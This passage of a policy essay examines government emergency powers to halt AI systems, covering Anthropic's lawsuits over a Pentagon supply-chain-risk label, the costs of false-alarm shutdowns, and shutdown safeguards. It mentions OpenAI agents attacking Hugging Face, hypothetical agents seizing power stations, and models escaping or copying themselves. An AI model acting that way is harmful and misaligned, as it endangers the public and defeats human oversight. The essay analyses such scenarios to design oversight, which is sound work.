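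The Pentagon used two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) ruled almost entirely for Anthropic. Judge Rita Lin found that the government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The memorandum relied on the idea that Anthropic could access its models after delivery. The government later backed away from this and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings people cannot inspect. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust a company that criticised it in the press.

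Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech. She called the government's claim an "empty invocation of national security" and found that officials had shown no urgency that would excuse them from hearing the company first. Days before punishing Anthropic, they had threatened to use the Defense Production Act on the grounds that the company was essential to national security, and they kept negotiating a contract with it afterwards.

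The appeals court in Washington, DC, ruled the opposite way on the other statute on 25 September, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing security work, according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The majority also rejected the claim of retaliation. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will.

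The government's best defence is that it was choosing a supplier, which Lin agreed it may do freely, but banning contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic went well beyond that choice. The courts did provide a check, but a slow one. Anthropic sued on 9 March and waited 171 days for the California judgment and 200 for the one in Washington, even though the Washington court had agreed to expedite the case. In April, that court refused to suspend the designation while the case proceeded. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against interference with the military during an active conflict. Judges are likely to be at least as cautious about suspending emergency measures if officials tell them that an AI system is escaping.

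### The cost of a false alarm

In 1976 an unusual strain of swine flu killed a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey. Experts feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, and President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. The pandemic never came, but about 45 million people had received the vaccine by December, when officials stopped the programme because of reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a condition that can cause paralysis. The vaccine probably caused about one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated.

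Ford's decision was defensible given what his advisers knew, and emergency decisions about AI would have the same difficulty. Real losses of control should be very rare compared with incidents that merely look alarming, so even careful officials would make many mistakes. Suppose they review 10,000 suspicious incidents, of which ten are real. If they recognise nine of the ten and mistake only 1% of the rest for real ones, they will order about 109 shutdowns, about 100 of them for false alarms.

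Whether about 11 false alarms for every correct shutdown is acceptable depends on what a shutdown costs. If each false alarm costs $1 million, perhaps because a service is down for an hour, the policy is worthwhile if each correct shutdown prevents about $11 million in harm. If each false alarm costs $1 billion, each correct shutdown must prevent about $11 billion. People who fear extinction would gladly accept either cost, but they should still want the first shutdown to be short and cheap, because a government can act on weaker evidence when false alarms cost less.

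False alarms may also make people ignore later warnings. In a 2009 study of American tornado warnings, Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found more deaths and injuries in areas where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false. Surveys of how people respond to warnings have produced more mixed results. People can at least see whether a tornado arrives, whereas a government that shuts down an AI system may never learn what the system would have done. Supporters and sceptics of the shutdown would both take the absence of harm afterwards as evidence that they had been right.

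In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) gives another reason to keep emergencies rare. Jackson uses the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of "normal accidents", failures that are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another. Putting AI agents into such systems should produce a steady series of incidents, some costing billions of dollars but nearly all well short of a national catastrophe. A government that treated each one as an emergency would always be under emergency rule.

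### Secrecy, rivalry and racing

Governments keep many security decisions secret, and nobody fully understands how AI models reach their answers. The law professor Ashley Deeks calls this combination a "double black box", a problem discussed in *The Double Black Box* (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025). Deeks writes about security agencies using AI, but the problem also arises when those agencies control AI. The public knows why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face largely because OpenAI let METR study the records and publish its findings. If officials had classified those records, researchers at other companies could not have checked their own systems for the same behaviour.

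Some secrecy is reasonable, since a full account of an attack can help the next attacker. Officials could withhold the working exploit and still publish what the model was trying to do, which matters most to research on misalignment.

Security agencies may also care about the wrong dangers. In a January 2026 memorandum on military AI, Hegseth told officials to put an "any lawful use" term in their AI contracts, under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". In the Washington case, the appeals court took seriously his warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). People worried about misalignment are more concerned about a model that nobody can stop than one that stops when it should not, but a defence ministry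 in wartime may have the opposite priority.

In a less extreme example, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and said the institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute continued to study loss of control. So a security agency can do good work on misalignment, but it may do less to help people who are refused a loan or a job by a biased system. Jackson argues that a country that suffers less damage from AI accidents keeps more of the benefits, so it could overtake a rival that developed the technology first. This argument might persuade officials who care mainly about rivalry.

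Harsh penalties may lead developers to hide problems, for example by calling an escape a test error. Aviation has a partial solution. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report their mistakes confidentially to NASA, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. Immunity from fines alone would not be enough for an AI company, which, unlike a pilot with little to gain by hiding a mistake, might lose billions of dollars in sales by admitting one. A law could also let the company keep running the model with closer monitoring if it reports promptly and the problem is contained.

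Announcing a halt could also speed up the work it is meant to stop. In 1958, as the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain prepared to suspend nuclear tests, the United States carried out 37 tests in Nevada in the seven weeks before the pause began. The pause still lasted almost three years. A rush to finish an AI model would be worse, because a hurried training run might produce the system the halt was meant to prevent. Negotiators could reduce the incentive to rush by making the limits apply from the day talks begin and banning the use of any model trained after that date. They would need a way to detect late training runs, and governments might still hope to keep one secret.

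### Violence by individuals

Police and prosecutors have linked at least one attack to fears that AI will cause human extinction. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Federal prosecutors charged a 20-year-old man and said he had a document warning of the danger AI poses to humanity. Pause AI, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI, condemned the attack and said the suspect had joined its public chat forum but had no role in the organisation.

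Five months earlier, *Wired* had reported that OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay inside because of a suspected threat from a man who had been part of the protest group Stop AI. Stop AI said it had warned the police and AI companies about him and that it remained committed to nonviolence.

Other violence has had different causes. Also in April 2026, someone shot at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note opposing data centres. Disputes over data centres usually concern electricity, water and noise.

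Two cases cannot show how much campaigners' language contributes to violence, and people have a right to warn of a danger they believe in. Yudkowsky and others who use the strongest language have argued publicly that individual violence is wrong and useless. The risk of violence probably rises when people hear both that everyone will die soon and that no lawful action can prevent it, which is a reason to offer them ordinary political ways to act. Governments could make matters worse by using emergency powers, justified by the danger of AI, to treat peaceful campaigners as suspects.

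### When is it just to securitize?

The political theorist Rita Floyd has tried to say when a government may treat an issue as a threat to survival and break normal rules to deal with it. Floyd, in *Symposium introduction*, sets out a theory of just securitization, modelled on the older theory of just war. It has five main conditions:

1. The threat is real and existential. Officials' sincere belief in it is not enough.
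2. The referent object, meaning whatever is in danger, deserves protection.
3. The government intends to protect it, and is not using the threat as an excuse.
4. The measures do not cause more harm than they seek to prevent.
5. They have a better chance of success than less harmful alternatives.

As E-International Relations' *Interview* explains, Floyd adds rules for conduct, including that the response must target the threat. A government must also return the issue to ordinary politics when the threat has passed.

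Two hypothetical measures would each break existing rules. In the first, a state fires missiles at a data centre in a country outside an AI treaty, where a company is training a model above the treaty's limit. In the second, AI agents running in a London data centre have seized control of power stations and cut electricity to hospitals. Ministers order the data centre closed for three days, although no law clearly allows it.

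| Condition | Missile strike abroad | Three-day closure in London |
|---|---|---|
| Real threat | Unproven, since the model is unfinished | Yes, if the attack endangers enough lives to count as existential |
| Legitimate referent object | Yes, humanity | Yes, the people who depend on the power supply |
| Right intention | Hard to establish if the two countries are rivals | Easier, especially if ministers reopen the site on time |
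| Proportionality | Fails if the strike carries a serious risk of a wider war | Probably, if other customers can move their essential services |
| Chance of success | Weak if the company has saved a copy elsewhere | Good if the agents have not spread |

The strike could pass if the target was isolated, every gentler measure had failed and inspectors had strong evidence that the model was about to escape. The closure would fail if the agents had only disabled a retailer's website, because the threat would not be existential. Ministers would then have no right to break the rules and would need an existing law that allowed them to act. Floyd's theory therefore gives legislators a reason to enact ordinary shutdown powers for the many incidents that are serious but do not threaten survival.

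Floyd's first condition, that the threat is real, is hard to apply to advanced AI. Rataj (2022), in *Beyond Floyd's Just Securitization Theory*, objects that judging whether a threat is real means judging capabilities and intentions, which are both highly uncertain. Rataj had states in mind. With AI, developers can measure some of a model's capabilities, but nobody has a dependable way to learn its goals. MIRI and its critics could each apply Floyd's conditions honestly and disagree about every measure, because they disagree about whether the threat is real.

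In *When is securitization morally required*, Floyd keeps the first four conditions but replaces the chance of success with last resort, so securitization becomes a duty only when a government has no adequate gentler option left. It is hard to argue today that this point has come, even for someone who expects extinction soon, because most countries have not yet tried inspections, licensing and off-switches.

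### What safeguards can do

A trigger written in advance limits what officials can treat as an emergency and gives judges something to check, though the judges may not agree. Lin decided that Anthropic did not meet one statute's definition of a supply chain risk, while the Washington court upheld the label under another. A trigger based on observable events, such as an AI system entering another organisation's computers without permission, would leave less room for dispute than one based on trust. But it might miss a new kind of danger, so a law could allow a very short pause for incidents that the trigger doesn't cover.

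Graduated steps, such as slowing a system down before shutting it off, limit the harm from mistakes. But they may be too slow, because a system that is copying itself may finish while officials are still on the first step. The law should let officials skip steps but require them to record why.

Expiry dates work only if someone other than the official who gave the order must approve its renewal. Emergencies declared under the 1976 Act expire unless renewed, but presidents have renewed the Iran emergency 47 times. *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* (Somin, 2026) argues that Congress now has an opportunity to impose tighter limits. Somin's proposals, written with the legal scholar Joshua Braver, include short expiry periods, congressional approval and closer review by judges, according to EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026).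 An emergency order on AI might end after 30 days unless the legislature voted to extend it. A divided legislature could let a necessary order lapse, though officials could issue a new one if they had new evidence.

Review has to be much faster than the 200 days Anthropic waited. A court or tribunal could decide within a week whether there was an emergency, as happens when American regulators ground an airline, and take longer over the other questions. The judges would need security clearances and technical advisers, or they would probably defer to whatever the government told them.

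A technical body independent of the ministry that gave the order could examine the system and publish a short report within days, and the order could end if the report did not support it. If the Pentagon had needed such a report before it acted, the weakness of its claim about Anthropic's access would have come out in March instead of August. Investigators need weeks to read the records of a large incident, so a first report will often be wrong in places, but it would still be better than a letter with no evidence.

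Compensation makes officials think about costs and makes companies more willing to cooperate, but paying a careless developer would reward carelessness. In Britain, the government pays farmers for healthy birds that it kills to stop an avian flu outbreak, but not for birds that have already died of the disease, so a farmer who reports early loses less. An AI law could likewise provide compensation for customers who lost an essential service, but for the developer only if it had reported the incident promptly or the alarm turned out to be false.

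Rehearsals expose faults that people miss on paper, but they are useless if nobody fixes those faults. In October 2016 the British government ran Exercise Cygnus, which simulated a severe flu pandemic. The official report concluded that the country's plans and capacity could not meet the extreme demands of such a pandemic. Ministers had carried out only some of the report's recommendations by the time Covid-19 arrived. An AI exercise should therefore end with a published list of fixes, a date for each and a second test.

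### The danger of having no powers ready

Governments act even when they have not been given shutdown powers, as the export order of June 2026 showed. This weakens the case for withholding such powers, which civil libertarians might prefer because it would keep the powers from outlasting the emergency that justified them.

Public pressure makes improvisation more likely. Klaassen and Frazier cite a September 2026 poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half said that development should pause. If an incident killed hundreds of people, a president would probably use whichever law was most readily available and leave the legal arguments for later.

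The opposite worry is that governments tend to use a power once they have it. American experience suggests that this depends on the power. The Brennan Center found 136 powers that become available in a national emergency, 96 of which require only the president's signature. Many appear never to have been used, whereas presidents invoke the International Emergency Economic Powers Act several times a year. That Act is broad, easy to use and useful for many ordinary foreign policy aims. A power to suspend one AI system for 30 days after a defined incident would be much less useful to a president with other aims.

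A narrow law offers no protection if officials can use a looser one instead. Congress would have to make the new procedure the only lawful way to shut down an AI system for safety reasons, and bar officials from using export controls and supply chain labels for that purpose. A president who used them anyway would be acting against the will of Congress, which is why President Truman's seizure of the steel mills failed.
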